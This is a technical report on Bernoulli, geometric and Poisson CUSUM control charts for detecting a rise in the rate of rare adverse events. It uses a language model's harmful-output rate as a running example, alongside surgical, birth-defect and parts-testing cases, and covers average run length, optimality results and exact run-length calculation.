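# Bernoulli and Poisson CUSUM charts for detecting a rise in the rate of rare adverse events

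## The problem of noticing that a rare event has become less rare

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart monitors results as they arrive and raises an alarm once the evidence of a change passes a set threshold. The Bernoulli CUSUM uses single yes/no outcomes, such as whether a patient died or a part works. The Poisson CUSUM uses counts of such outcomes over a period of time. Both belong to statistical process control, a branch of statistics that grew up around factory inspection and has since spread to births, surgery and many other areas. People usually use these charts to find out quickly whether something bad that used to be rare has started to happen more often.

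Suppose a language model answers questions from the public, a checker marks every output as harmful or not, and about 1 output in 100,000 is normally harmful. Each block of 100,000 outputs then contains one harmful output on average, but the count varies by chance. A block with three probably doesn't mean the model has got worse, because about one block in twelve has three or more even when the rate is unchanged. Five or more in one block looks much more alarming, since the chance of that is only about 1 in 270. But 100 million outputs make a thousand such blocks, and on average three or four of them will have five or more by chance alone.

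The operator needs a rule, fixed beforehand, that specifies for any history of outputs whether to raise the alarm, and a way to score that rule over a long stretch of use. Asking how surprising the latest block is isn't enough if the question will be repeated for each new block.

### A rate that jumps at an unknown moment

The standard model is simple. Each inspected case (an output, a birth, an operation) is an observation, with the value 1 if the adverse event occurred and 0 if it did not. An observation with the value 1 is an event. The observations are independent of one another. Up to some moment each has the same small probability of being an event, the baseline rate p0. From observation number ν (the Greek letter nu) onwards the probability is higher:

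P(observation i is an event) = p0 if i < ν, and p1 if i ≥ ν

Nobody knows ν, and the rise may never happen. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) sets out the same model for a hospital, where the observations are patients, an event is a bad outcome within a fixed number of days, and the failure rate rises from patient ν on. The process is "in control" while the rate is at p0 and "out of control" after the rise, terms that come from factories. The rate ratio, R, is the raised rate divided by the baseline, so a doubling is R = 2. A designer has to pick p1 in advance as the raised rate worth detecting, and the real rise may be bigger or smaller.

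Two of the assumptions may not hold. The first is that the rate jumps to a new level and stays there, whereas a real rate might rise gradually. The second is that events are independent, which is doubtful for many streams. A user who finds a prompt that works and sends it fifty times will produce a cluster of harmful outputs even though the AI model hasn't changed. Counts that vary more than the statistical model allows are called overdispersed, and Woodall (2006) warns in *The Use of Control Charts in Health-Care and Public-Health Surveillance* that overdispersion can cause a great many more false alarms.

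### False alarms and delay

A false alarm is an alarm that comes before the change. If the alarm comes after the change, the detection delay is the number of observations between the two. The run length is the number of observations from the start of monitoring, or from the change, to the alarm, and its mean is the average run length, or ARL. For a process in control, the ARL is the mean distance between false alarms, and bigger is better. For a process out of control it measures delay, and smaller is better. (Some authors count plotted points instead of observations. Woodall points out that the two differ when a chart gets a new point only at each event, so the count here is always in observations.)

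Woodall notes that repeated testing will eventually reject a true hypothesis with probability one, so a chart that runs indefinitely is certain to give a false alarm. It will also eventually signal any lasting rise, so the designer can only choose how long each kind of alarm takes.

Suppose the language model's operator tolerates one false alarm per 1,000 expected baseline events, where the expected number of events is the number of observations times p0. That means one false alarm per 100 million outputs at a baseline of 1 in 100,000, but one per million observations at a baseline of 1 in 1,000. Counting in expected baseline events makes streams with different baselines comparable.

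Another approach is to cap the probability that the alarm comes too early. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) recounts how Albert Shiryaev found the rule that minimises average delay under that kind of cap. The cap requires either a fixed monitoring period or a probability distribution for the time of the change. An engineer might have such a distribution for a machine part with a long record of wear, but it is hard to see how anyone could justify one for a deployed language model. The in-control ARL does not require one.

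An operator who wants to detect a change sooner has to accept more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) shows this on a stream of normally distributed noise whose mean moves from 0 to 0.1 at sample 500. One rule raises the alarm 60 samples after the change, and an attempt to shorten that delay causes a false alarm at sample 112. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) describes a good policy as one that minimises the loss from late detection while keeping the loss from false alarms within a limit.

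Once a minimum in-control ARL is set to limit false alarms, no single rule gives the shortest expected delay for every possible moment of change, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work. Lorden dealt with this by judging a rule by its worst case over all the moments at which the change might come.

A crude rule shows what the trade looks like for the language model: raise the alarm whenever a harmful output follows the previous one within g outputs. If p is the current rate, each new event sets off the alarm with probability 1 − (1 − p)^g, and events arrive every 1/p outputs on average, so the mean number of outputs to the alarm is

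1 / (p × [1 − (1 − p)^g])

This is the calculation that Chan, Lin and colleagues (2002), in *Cumulative probability control charts for geometric and exponential process characteristics*, use for charts of the gaps between defects. With p0 at 1 in 100,000 the arithmetic gives:

| Largest gap that raises the alarm | Mean distance between false alarms | Mean delay if the rate doubles | Mean delay if the rate rises tenfold |
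|---|---|---|---|
| 100 outputs | 100 million | 25 million | 1 million |
| 1,000 outputs | 10 million | 2.5 million | 105,000 |

Accepting ten times as many false alarms cuts the delay to about a tenth. The first row, which meets the operator's tolerance, is pretty dismal, because about 500 harmful outputs go by between a doubling of the rate and the alarm. Part of that delay is unavoidable under any rule because the events are rare. But part of it is avoidable, because this rule uses only the latest gap. Five moderately short gaps in a row are decent evidence of a rise, and the rule ignores that evidence.

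### Why the textbook proportion chart fails

An ordinary quality-control course would start somewhere else, with the p-chart, which tracks the proportion of defective items in successive samples. Walter Shewhart developed it in the early twentieth century, as Knoth and Steinmetz recount. The inspector takes batches of n items, plots the proportion of bad ones in each, and raises the alarm when a point falls outside limits three standard deviations either side of the mean:

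p0 ± 3 × √(p0(1 − p0)/n)

If the proportions follow a bell curve, a point lands above the upper limit by luck about once in 740 batches.

For the language model, with batches of 1,000 outputs, the standard deviation is 0.0001 and the upper limit is 0.00031, or 0.31 of a harmful output per batch. About 99% of batches contain no harmful outputs. Every other batch contains at least one, which makes its proportion 0.001 or more and puts it over the limit. The chart therefore raises an alarm at practically every harmful output, so it is in effect an incident log. These alarms come about once per 100,000 outputs, a thousand times as often as the one false alarm per 100 million that the operator wanted. The lower limit is negative, so no batch can fall below it to show an improvement.

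Chan and colleagues describe the same failure in manufacturing. When defects are rare enough, the upper limit drops below 1/n, so every defect triggers a signal.

The problem here is that low counts do not follow a bell curve. In a batch of n independent observations, the number of events has a binomial distribution, and the chance of exactly k events is the number of ways to choose k of the n observations, times p^k, times (1 − p)^(n−k). As n grows and p shrinks with the expected count λ = np held fixed, the number of ways times p^k approaches λ^k/k!, and (1 − p)^(n−k) approaches e^(−λ). The result is the Poisson distribution, e^(−λ)λ^k/k!, which depends on n and p only through their product. For a block of 100,000 outputs, λ is 1, which gives a 37% chance of no harmful output, 37% of one, 18% of two and 8% of three or more (the "one block in twelve" above). At this baseline, no probability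 for such a block is off by more than about 1 in 100,000. Woodall describes health researchers similarly grouping births by time interval to get counts that are approximately Poisson. For small λ the distribution is lopsided, with most of its probability near zero and a tail to the right, so a symmetric band around the mean fits it badly.

The inspector can improve the p-chart somewhat by choosing a better batch size, but the results are erratic. With batches of 9,100 outputs, the upper limit is just under one event, so a single harmful output raises the alarm and false alarms come about every 105,000 outputs. With batches of 9,200, the limit is just above one, so an alarm takes two harmful outputs in a batch and false alarms come about every 2.3 million outputs. Most people would pick the batch size for convenience, yet a 1% increase makes false alarms 22 times rarer. Chan and colleagues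 cite examples in which every defect in a data set raises an alarm at one sample size and none does at a slightly larger one.

In very large batches, the number of harmful outputs again roughly follows a bell curve. A batch of a million outputs has an expected ten harmful ones, and an alarm set at twenty gives a false alarm roughly once every 290 million outputs, comfortably within tolerance. But the operator has to wait for the batch to fill. If the rate rose tenfold at the start of a batch, the twentieth harmful output would typically arrive after 200,000 outputs, but the alarm would not sound until the remaining 800,000 had been produced, including about eighty more harmful ones.

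The severity of these problems depends on the expected number of events per batch, and they may not matter for moderately rare events. The textbook chapter *SPC Charts for Rare Events* examines 2,193 births with 16 cases of oxygen deprivation, a rate of 0.7%. More than half of the two-week periods had no case. The chapter concludes that the p-chart "remains useful" there for detecting deterioration, though its lower limit cannot show an improvement, and that longer periods would slow detection. *A Review and perspective on surveillance of Bernoulli processes* (Szarka and Woodall, 2011) calls the standard binomial charts "no longer useful" for very clean manufacturing processes and for birth defects. That is also true at a rate of 1 in 100,000, with any batch size that would give a prompt alarm.

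### Where the methods came from

The main alternative is the CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, before most of these complaints were made. It adds up evidence from one observation to the next instead of judging each batch on its own. Versions for Poisson counts followed from 1960.

Monitoring rare events became prominent in the 1970s, with birth defects. Woodall traces this work back to Morton and Lindsten, who in 1976 proposed running a sequential test repeatedly to detect a rise in Down's syndrome. Two years later Chen proposed what became the Sets method, which raises an alarm when several successive gaps between malformations are all short. Birth registries suited such monitoring because they recorded every birth, so no sampling was needed. But unlike a factory manager, who can stop the line and fix the machine, public-health officials can't quickly return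 a population to its old rate, so a chart may go on raising alarms after the first.

Manufacturers ran into the same problem as their processes improved. Once a process made only a handful of bad items per 100,000, the p-chart was useless, and Calvin in 1983 and Goh in 1987 turned to counting the good items between bad ones. Chan and colleagues give the example of a machine that bonds gold wires inside computer chips and normally spoils 1 joint in 10,000. Their chart applies the same crude gap rule, signaling deterioration only if a defective joint comes within 13 joints of the previous defective one.

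Reynolds and Stoumbos worked out the Bernoulli CUSUM in detail in 1999, and surgery took it up almost at once. In 2000 Steiner and colleagues used it to follow whether a surgeon's death rate had moved from an acceptable baseline, an application that *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026) calls the first major one in the field. Surgery added a complication that wire bonding lacks, since patients differ enormously in how likely they are to die on the table, and the chart has to allow for each patient's risk. (Lie and colleagues had already done something similar in 1993, with mothers' ages and Down's syndrome.)

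Some of the health research developed separately from the industrial research, which affected how new methods were tested. Woodall complains that health researchers typically tested a method only at the size of increase it was designed to detect, and often on a single case study, whereas industrial statisticians would compare competing methods over a range of increases. Many claims that one chart beats another rest on such limited tests.

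By the end of this report, a reader should be able to estimate how many events will occur before a chart detects a doubling or a tenfold rise in their rate, given a known baseline and a tolerable rate of false alarms. It is harder to judge whether a better chart would help much, or whether detection is limited mainly by the rarity of the event, an unreliable baseline or a checker that mislabels outputs.

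## The Bernoulli CUSUM and why it takes the form it does

Unlike the gap rule, the Bernoulli CUSUM keeps a running score over many observations. The score is based on how much more probable the recent observations would be if the rate had risen to p1 than if it were still p0.

### From a likelihood ratio to a running sum

An event is p1/p0 times as probable under the raised rate as at the baseline. A clean observation is (1 − p1)/(1 − p0) times as probable, which is slightly less than 1. Statisticians call these numbers likelihood ratios. Because the observations are independent, the ratio for a whole run of them is the product of the single ratios, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Each observation therefore gets a score W:

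- event: W = ln(p1/p0)
- no event: W = ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0))

For the language model and a doubling of its rate, a harmful output scores +0.693 and a clean one scores about −0.00001.

If the operator knew that the only possible moment of change was observation ν, the evidence for a change would be the sum of the scores from ν onwards. (Earlier observations have the same probability either way, so they drop out.) Since nobody knows ν, the chart uses whichever ν gives the largest sum:

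S_n = the largest value of W_ν + W_(ν+1) + … + W_n over all ν up to n, or 0 if every such sum is negative

This seems to require n separate sums after n observations, but a single running total is enough:

S_n = max(0, S_(n−1) + W_n)

To see why, suppose S_(n−1) is the largest sum up to the previous observation. The new observation adds the same W_n to every candidate's sum, so their ranking doesn't change. If the largest sum falls below zero, a change starting with the next observation explains the data better than any earlier change, and later observations can't reverse this. The chart can therefore drop all the earlier candidates, which it does by resetting to zero. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* gives the same scores and reset for hospital outcomes, and it expresses a related chart for survival times explicitly as a maximum over possible change times.

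Suppose p0 is 0.01, p1 is 0.025, and the first two events come at observations 100 and 130. An event scores 0.916 and a clean observation scores −0.0153. The chart stays at zero until observation 100, jumps to 0.916, drifts down to 0.47 over the next 29 clean observations and jumps to 1.39 at observation 130. The exponential of 1.39 is about 4, so the data are about four times as probable if the rate rose at observation 100 as if it never rose. If the rate had risen at observation 1, the same data would be slightly less probable than under no change, because the first 99 clean observations are evidence against an early rise. When the chart raises an alarm, the point where it last left zero is the best estimate of when the rate rose.

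The factor of four is not the odds that the event rate has risen. It is calculated from the starting point that gives the strongest evidence of a rise, chosen after seeing the data, and any long series will have some starting point that gives fairly strong evidence even when the rate has not risen. The designer therefore sets the alarm threshold by calculating how often false alarms will occur, rather than by choosing a likelihood ratio that seems convincing.

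The same chart can also be derived from the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s. Wald's test adds up the same scores until the total leaves a band between a lower and an upper limit. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) recounts the proof that, for independent observations, no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. Wald's test ends once it reaches a decision, but monitoring has no natural end, so Page's chart in effect runs one such test after another, with the lower limit at zero. Each time a test ends in "no change", a new one starts, and the chart raises the alarm when a test ends in "change".

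### Rescaling the score

Scores like 0.693 and −0.00001 are awkward to plot. In their 1999 paper, Reynolds and Stoumbos divided everything by the difference between the two scores. The chart becomes

B_t = max(0, B_(t−1) + X_t − k), with an alarm when B_t reaches h

where X_t is 1 for an event and 0 otherwise. Every observation takes away k, the reference value, and an event adds 1. The threshold h is the old threshold divided by the same number, so the rescaled chart raises its alarms at exactly the same observations. The division also fixes k:

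k = −ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)) / ln(p1(1 − p0) / (p0(1 − p1)))

When both rates are small, the numerator is very nearly p1 − p0 and the denominator very nearly ln(p1/p0), which gives a simpler form:

k ≈ (p1 − p0) / ln(p1/p0)

For p0 = 0.01 and p1 = 0.025, the full formula gives 0.01639, or about 1/61, and the low-rate form gives 0.01637, so the approximation is good even at a baseline of 1%. For detecting a doubling of the language model's rate, both forms give about 1/69,300. One harmful output then raises the chart from zero to almost 1, and about 69,300 clean outputs bring it back to zero.

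The low-rate form also shows how the choice of p1 affects the chart's memory. The effect of one event wears off after ln(R)/(R − 1) expected baseline events, where R is the rate ratio, whatever the baseline rate. This is 0.693 for a doubling and 0.256 for a tenfold rise, the latter being about 25,600 outputs in the running example. A short memory is enough to detect a large rise because the events will be close together, but detecting a small rise requires older events to count for longer.

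The reference value k always lies between the baseline rate p0 and the design rate p1. At a true rate p, the chart changes by p − k per observation on average, before any resets. It therefore tends to fall towards zero at the baseline rate and to rise at the design rate. In the language model's case, k is 1.44 per 100,000, so the chart still falls on average after a 30% rise in harmful outputs. It would eventually raise the alarm, but only through a chance run of events, much as in a false alarm.

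### Two failures in 25

*Statistical Framework for Planning a Shelf Life Program with Binary Performance Data* (Crowder, 2023) describes the chart for Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear-weapons laboratory that tests components on a pass/fail basis. The example uses h = 1 and k = 0.04, with a simulated series in which, on average, 1% of the first 100 parts and 6% of the next 100 are defective.

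The first failure comes at part 62 and takes the chart from zero to 0.96. Each good part then removes 0.04, so the chart is back at zero by part 86. The next failure, at part 123, lifts it to 0.96 again. Eight good parts bring it down to 0.64, and a failure at part 132 raises it to 1.60, which is over the threshold. The alarm comes on the 32nd part made at the higher rate.

With these settings, the chart raises the alarm exactly when two failures fall within 25 consecutive parts, counting both failures. If the second failure is the 25th part, the chart reaches exactly 1.00, so the window would shrink to 24 parts in some versions, which require the chart to exceed h, not just reach it. In Crowder's simulations, the median run length is about 410 parts at a 1% failure rate and about 30 at 6%.

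The formula gives a k of about 0.028 for a rise from 1% to 6%. The illustration's k of 0.04 fits a rise to about 10%, which Saccucci, Lucas and colleagues say the same two-in-25 scheme is meant to detect (*A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM*).

The crude gap rule, which raises an alarm whenever two harmful outputs come within 100 outputs of each other, is also a CUSUM, with h = 1 and k = 1/101. Solving the formula backwards shows that this k suits a rise from 1 in 100,000 to nearly 9 in 100. That is about 8,700 times the baseline, so it isn't surprising that the rule was so slow to detect a doubling.

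With a higher threshold, several moderately short gaps between events can together raise the alarm. For any h, the chart raises the alarm when some stretch of w observations, ending at the current one, contains at least h + k × w events. Crowder's second example, a real electronic part, has h = 3 and k = 0.0105, which he describes as an alarm for four or more failures within about 95 parts. Five failures within 190 parts also raise the alarm, even if no four of them fall within 95. In effect, the chart checks windows of every length at once, and longer windows need more events to raise the alarm.

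In the same example, the engineers departed from the formula for k. The acceptable failure rate was 0.5% and the unacceptable rate 5%, which gives a k of about 0.02. They wanted a median of at least 8,000 parts before a false alarm, and several pairs of h and k achieved that. Crowder chose the smaller k of 0.0105 because it detected rises to 1% or 2% sooner, although it was slower to detect rises to 3% and above. The formula gives that k for a rise to about 1.9%, so the chart was in effect designed for that rate instead of 5%. Applied to past production data, the chart raised an alarm near part 1,800, where four failures had come within 61 parts. The higher failure rate did not last, and the rate over the whole record was 0.2%.

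### What is optimal about it

The CUSUM has stronger theoretical support than most control charts, but that support is specific to one criterion. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, used this criterion to show that simple rules come close to the best possible performance when false alarms are very rare.

For each possible moment of change, Lorden's criterion uses the average delay that follows the earlier observations that would make the rule slowest to react. It then takes the longest of these averages. *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) describes the result as the longest average delay, guaranteed however the observations behaved before the change. The best rule makes this figure as small as possible while keeping the in-control ARL at or above a chosen value, γ (gamma).

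The CUSUM never falls below zero, and a higher value can only bring the alarm forward. The worst history is therefore one that leaves the chart at zero just before the rate rises, so the worst-case delay is the average run length from zero at the raised rate.

Lorden's result was asymptotic, meaning that it held in the limit as γ grew. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that Page's rule is exactly optimal. No other rule that looks at the same observations and has the same in-control ARL, however complicated, has a shorter worst-case delay. (The theorem does not promise that a designer can get any in-control ARL they like. A Bernoulli chart moves in steps, and *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) notes that it will generally miss a target ARL by some amount.)

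Lorden also found that, for large γ, the best achievable delay is roughly ln(γ)/D, where D is the average score per observation after the rise, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a doubling in the language model's rate, D is about 0.0000039 per output. Making false alarms ten times rarer then adds ln(10)/D to the delay, which is about 600,000 outputs, or about twelve more harmful outputs at the doubled rate. Under the gap rule, the same improvement multiplied the delay by ten.

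The formula is much less reliable for the total delay. Counting γ in single outputs gives a delay of 4.8 million outputs, but treating each block of 100,000 outputs as one observation gives 1.8 million, although the problem is practically the same. The formula leaves out constant terms, which matter a great deal when events are rare.

Some statisticians think Lorden's criterion is too pessimistic. Pollak's alternative averages the detection delay over all histories that have not yet set off an alarm, rather than using the worst one, so its value for a given rule is never larger than Lorden's. Moustakides (2008), in *Sequential Change Detection Revisited*, replies that the two criteria describe different situations. Pollak's assumes that the moment of change is independent of the earlier observations, while Lorden's allows those observations to carry information about what triggers the change.

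Both situations seem plausible for a language model. A software update on a fixed date does not depend on recent outputs, so Lorden's worst case would be too pessimistic. But an operator might relax a filter because there had been no harmful outputs for weeks. The change would then come when the chart was at zero, so the worst case would be realistic.

The theorem also requires the observations to be independent and p0 and p1 to be the true rates before and after the change. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) notes that these optimality results hold for the true log-likelihood ratio. A chart tuned to a doubling will still work if the rate rises tenfold, but a chart tuned to a tenfold rise would have a shorter worst-case delay. An error in the baseline can be more serious. If the rate of harmful outputs has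 always been 1.5 per 100,000, it is already above the k of 1.44 per 100,000, and the chart will climb until it signals, even though the rate has not changed.

Even with the right rates, the best k depends on how delay is measured. Bourke (2021), in *CUSUM design for detection of event-rate increases for a Poisson process*, studied the version of the chart that uses waiting times between events, and says its tables also work for Bernoulli charts with baselines up to about 0.5%. In one comparison, he started the charts halfway to their thresholds, allowed a false alarm every 100 events on average, and looked for a doubling of the rate. The standard formula gave an average delay of 7.93 events, compared with 7.75 for the best k he found. When he measured the delay in charts that had been running for a long time, his recommended settings gave shorter delays than the formula in all 90 combinations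 of shift size and false-alarm rate, under each of two assumptions about when a shift can occur. The largest reduction was about 10%, for small shifts and frequent false alarms. These gains are modest, so the formula remains a sensible starting point even where the theorem does not strictly apply.

### Counting the gaps instead

Between events the Bernoulli CUSUM can only fall or stay at zero, so it can never raise an alarm on a clean observation. Nothing is lost if the operator leaves the chart alone until the next event and then subtracts k for every observation since the last one. With k at 1/69,300, a series of harmful outputs might go like this:

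| Harmful output | Outputs since the previous one | Chart just before it | Chart just after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (long clean stretch) | 0 | 1.00 |
| Second | 40,000 | 0.42 | 1.42 |
| Third | 30,000 | 0.99 | 1.99 |
| Fourth | 20,000 | 1.70 | 2.70 |
| Fifth | 120,000 | 0.97 | 1.97 |

Three fairly short gaps in a row raise the chart, though none of them would have triggered the gap rule. One long gap then reverses part of the rise.

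This is essentially the geometric CUSUM, which Bourke had introduced in 1991 under another name. It takes its present name from the geometric distribution, which the gaps between events follow when the rate is constant. Write k as 1/m, with m a whole number, and let Y_j be the number of observations after the previous event, up to and including event j. The geometric chart is

G_j = max(0, G_(j−1) + m − Y_j)

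A gap shorter than m raises G, and a longer gap lowers it. In the table, m is 69,300, and multiplying the third column by m gives the values of G, which are 0, 29,300, 68,600, 117,900 and 67,200. The geometric chart therefore shows the value of the Bernoulli chart just before each event, in units of 1/m. The event then adds 1 to the Bernoulli chart and the observation subtracts k, for a net increase of (m − 1)/m.

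Chang and Gan proved in 2001, and Saccucci and colleagues restate, that a Bernoulli chart with reference value 1/m and threshold h raises alarms at the same observations as a geometric chart with reference value m and threshold m × h − m + 1, provided their starting values also correspond. For p0 = 0.01 and p1 = 0.025, a Bernoulli chart with reference value k = 1/61 and threshold h = 320/61 matches a geometric chart with reference value 61 and threshold 260.

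The starting values are easy to get wrong. A geometric chart that starts at w matches a Bernoulli chart that starts at (w + m − 1)/m. A geometric chart that starts at zero therefore has a headstart of (m − 1)/m, or nearly one whole event, as though an event had occurred just before monitoring began. In the two-in-25 scheme, a single failure among the first 24 parts then triggers an alarm. At a 1% failure rate, Saccucci and colleagues calculate an in-control ARL of 567 parts when the Bernoulli chart starts at zero and 467 with the headstart, a difference equal to the average wait of 100 parts for one failure.

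The headstart also shortens the delay when the rate is already high at the start. Several published comparisons, including Chang and Gan's own, therefore reported that the geometric chart was the more sensitive of the two. The headstart's effect disappears once either chart has gone through a long run without adverse events.

The choice between the two forms is therefore practical. Saccucci and colleagues suggest the geometric form where people update the chart by hand, because it changes only when an event occurs. For the language model at its baseline rate, that is one update per 100,000 outputs on average, though the checker still has to inspect every output and count the clean ones. Saccucci and colleagues find the Bernoulli form simpler where the data arrive automatically, or where the operator also wants to detect a fall in the rate. A long clean stretch is evidence of a fall, but the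 geometric chart can't reflect it until the next event ends the stretch.

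## What "average run length" measures, and how comparisons go wrong

Although the Bernoulli and geometric charts are equivalent, published comparisons have reported different average run lengths (ARLs) for them. An ARL depends on what the analyst counts, on the chart's value when the rate rises, and on whether the rise coincides with an event. These choices can change the reported delay for the same chart by a third.

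### Points and observations

Dividing a geometric chart's ARL in points by p converts it to observations, since events come every 1/p observations on average.

The geometric chart with reference value 61 and threshold 260 is designed to detect a rise from 1% to 2.5%. When the rate rises, its mean run length falls from about 291 points to 12, a factor of 24. Counted in observations, it falls from 29,149 to 487, a factor of 60, because points arrive 2.5 times as fast after the rise. Either count is legitimate, but a table that mixes them can't be used to compare charts. Inconsistent terminology makes the counts harder to tell apart. Saccucci and colleagues list three names for the count of observations: average number inspected, average number of observations to signal, and average number of items sampled.

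### Why single runs stray so far from the average

Crowder simulated the chart for Sandia's electronic part, with h = 3 and k = 0.0105, at a failure rate of 1%, double the acceptable 0.5%. The alarm came within 172 parts in 5% of the runs, within 881 in half of them, and after more than 3,500 in the slowest 5%. Even for one chart and one size of rise, then, the slowest 5% of detections took at least 20 times as long as the fastest 5%.

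Run lengths vary widely because each time the chart returns to zero, earlier observations no longer affect it, and the next climb has the same chance of reaching the threshold as the last. The number of failed climbs before a successful one has a long right tail. When the process is in control, nearly all climbs fail, and the run length is close to exponential. The median of an exponential distribution is 69% of its mean, and 5% of runs last more than three times the mean.

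Delays after a rise fit this pattern less well, because the chart can't reach its threshold until a few events have occurred (at least four for Sandia's chart). The median delay for that chart is 881 parts and the 5th percentile is 172, whereas an exponential distribution with the same median would have its 5th percentile at 65.

Crowder uses the median because of this skew. A required median of at least 8,000 parts before a false alarm corresponds to an ARL of about 11,500. The ARL is still better for estimating how many false alarms to expect. If the in-control ARL is 100 million outputs and an operator restarts the chart after each alarm, the operator can expect about ten false alarms in a billion outputs, however skewed the run lengths are.

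### The chance of a false alarm within a stated period

An operator may care more about the chance of a false alarm this year than about the average wait for one. For an in-control CUSUM the two are easy to convert, because the run length is nearly exponential:

P(false alarm within T observations) ≈ 1 − e^(−T/ARL)

With an ARL of 100 million, the language model's chart has a 9.5% chance of a false alarm in the first 10 million outputs and a 63% chance in the first 100 million. These figures assume that the time to a false alarm is exponentially distributed, in which case *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* concludes that the ARL fully describes the false-alarm rate.

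A high ARL does not always make an early false alarm unlikely. Suppose a rule uses a coin toss at the start to decide whether to raise the alarm immediately or after 200 million outputs. Its ARL is about 100 million outputs, but it has a 50% chance of giving a false alarm immediately.

*Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) derives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. If the chance of a false alarm at each observation is at most α, the chance of at least one in the first m observations is at most m × α. With α at 1 in 100 million, the chance over 10 million observations is at most 10%, very close to the exponential figure. Without further assumptions, though, the same α guarantees an ARL of only about 50 million.

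If monitoring has a planned end, the ordinary ARL can be longer than the whole monitoring period. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) uses a truncated ARL for short production runs, which counts a run of I inspections without an alarm as length I + 1. If the operator will replace the language model after 50 million outputs, an ARL of 100 million means a 39% chance of a false alarm before the replacement, and that probability is probably more useful than the ARL.

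*CUSUM procedures for health care surveillance* (Jiang, Shu and colleagues, 2013) compared CUSUM-type methods for populations whose size changes over time, and found that which method did best depended on the performance measure. It recommends designing and judging the charts by a probability instead of the ARL.

### Computing run lengths exactly

The ARL of a Bernoulli CUSUM can be calculated exactly as well as simulated. If k = 1/m, the chart moves in steps of 1/m. An observation without an event lowers it by one step, unless it is already at zero, and an event raises it by m − 1 steps. The next value depends only on the present one, so the chart is a Markov chain.

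Let L_i be the mean number of observations to the alarm when the chart is i steps above zero. One observation passes and the chart moves, so

L_i = 1 + (1 − p) × L_(i−1) + p × L_(i+m−1)

When the chart is at zero, an observation without an adverse event leaves it there, so L_0 replaces L_(i−1). Once the chart is at or above the threshold, the number of further observations is zero.

The two-in-25 scheme, with m = 25 and h = 1, is small enough to solve by hand. Starting from zero, the chart waits 1/p observations on average for an event, which takes it to step 24. A second event among the next 24 observations raises the alarm, and otherwise the chart is back at zero. The chance of that second event is A = 1 − (1 − p)^24, and the equations give

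L_0 = (1/p) × (1 + 1/A)

At a 1% failure rate, A is 0.214 and L_0 is 566.6 parts, which agrees with the exact figure that Saccucci and colleagues give.

For a higher threshold the analyst collects the equations into a matrix. Let R hold the probability of moving from each value below the threshold to each other such value in one observation. The equations become L = 1 + RL, where 1 stands for a column of ones, and their solution is

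ARL = (I − R)^(−1) 1

where I is the identity matrix. Brook and Evans introduced this method in 1972. One calculation gives the ARL from every possible starting value. The chart with h = 320/61 and k = 1/61 has 320 possible values, so a computer has to solve only 320 equations. The language model's chart would have several hundred thousand, but each equation contains at most three unknowns, and Saccucci and colleagues cite a linear-time method published in 2018.

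A chart for continuous measurements can take any value between zero and the threshold, not just values on a grid. Its average run length satisfies an integral equation that rarely has a closed solution, as Polunchenko (2016) explains in *A Note on Efficient Performance Evaluation of the Cumulative Sum Chart*. The usual method divides the range between zero and the threshold into narrow intervals and solves the resulting matrix equation, which gives an approximate answer. The calculation for the Bernoulli chart is exact except for the computer's rounding error.

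### A formula for quick estimates

A designer trying out thresholds may want something simpler than a matrix. Since the CUSUM is a sequence of Wald's tests, Polunchenko can express its ARL in terms of a single test. For a chart starting at zero, the ARL is the mean length of one test divided by the chance that the test ends at the upper limit. Treating the chart's path as a continuous random movement, known as a diffusion, and applying Wald's approximations to both quantities gives

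in-control ARL ≈ (e^b − b − 1) / I0

detection delay ≈ (e^(−b) + b − 1) / I1

Here I0 is the average amount by which the log-likelihood score falls per observation at the baseline rate, and I1 is the D in Lorden's formula, its average rise per observation at the design rate. The quantity b is the threshold in units of the log-likelihood score, with an allowance for overshoot. The allowance is necessary because a real chart jumps by almost a whole event at a time and usually lands above the threshold. For rare events and modest rises the overshoot averages about a third of an event, so

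b ≈ (h + 1/3) × ln(p1(1 − p0) / (p0(1 − p1)))

For the chart with h = 320/61, designed for a rise from 1% to 2.5%, b is 5.20, I0 is 0.00595 and I1 is 0.00802. The formulas give an in-control ARL of 29,335 and a delay of 524, while the exact values are 29,249 and 527. Leaving out the third of an event would lower the estimated in-control ARL to about 21,300, more than a quarter below the exact value.

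For other kinds of data, the correction is harder to find. *Online change-point detection for a transient change* (2021) describes an overshoot-corrected approximation as extremely accurate, but notes that its correction term requires heavy numerical computation. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) derives a much simpler lower bound, which is that the in-control ARL is always greater than e raised to the uncorrected threshold. This bound is nearly useless for rare events because it doesn't reflect how little each event-free observation moves the score. For the chart just described, it is only 133 observations.

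For a doubling of the language model's rate, with an in-control ARL of 100 million, the formulas give a threshold of about 8 events and a delay of about 1.2 million outputs, compared with 25 million for the gap rule.

### Where the chart is when the rate rises

The delays calculated so far are for a chart that is at zero when the rate rises. The average delay from this starting point is the zero-state ARL, which is the worst case for a Bernoulli CUSUM. A chart that has been running for months may be anywhere below its threshold. The steady-state ARL averages the ARLs from all these positions, weighting each by the proportion of time the chart spends there. The chart in the last example is at zero about 40% of the time.

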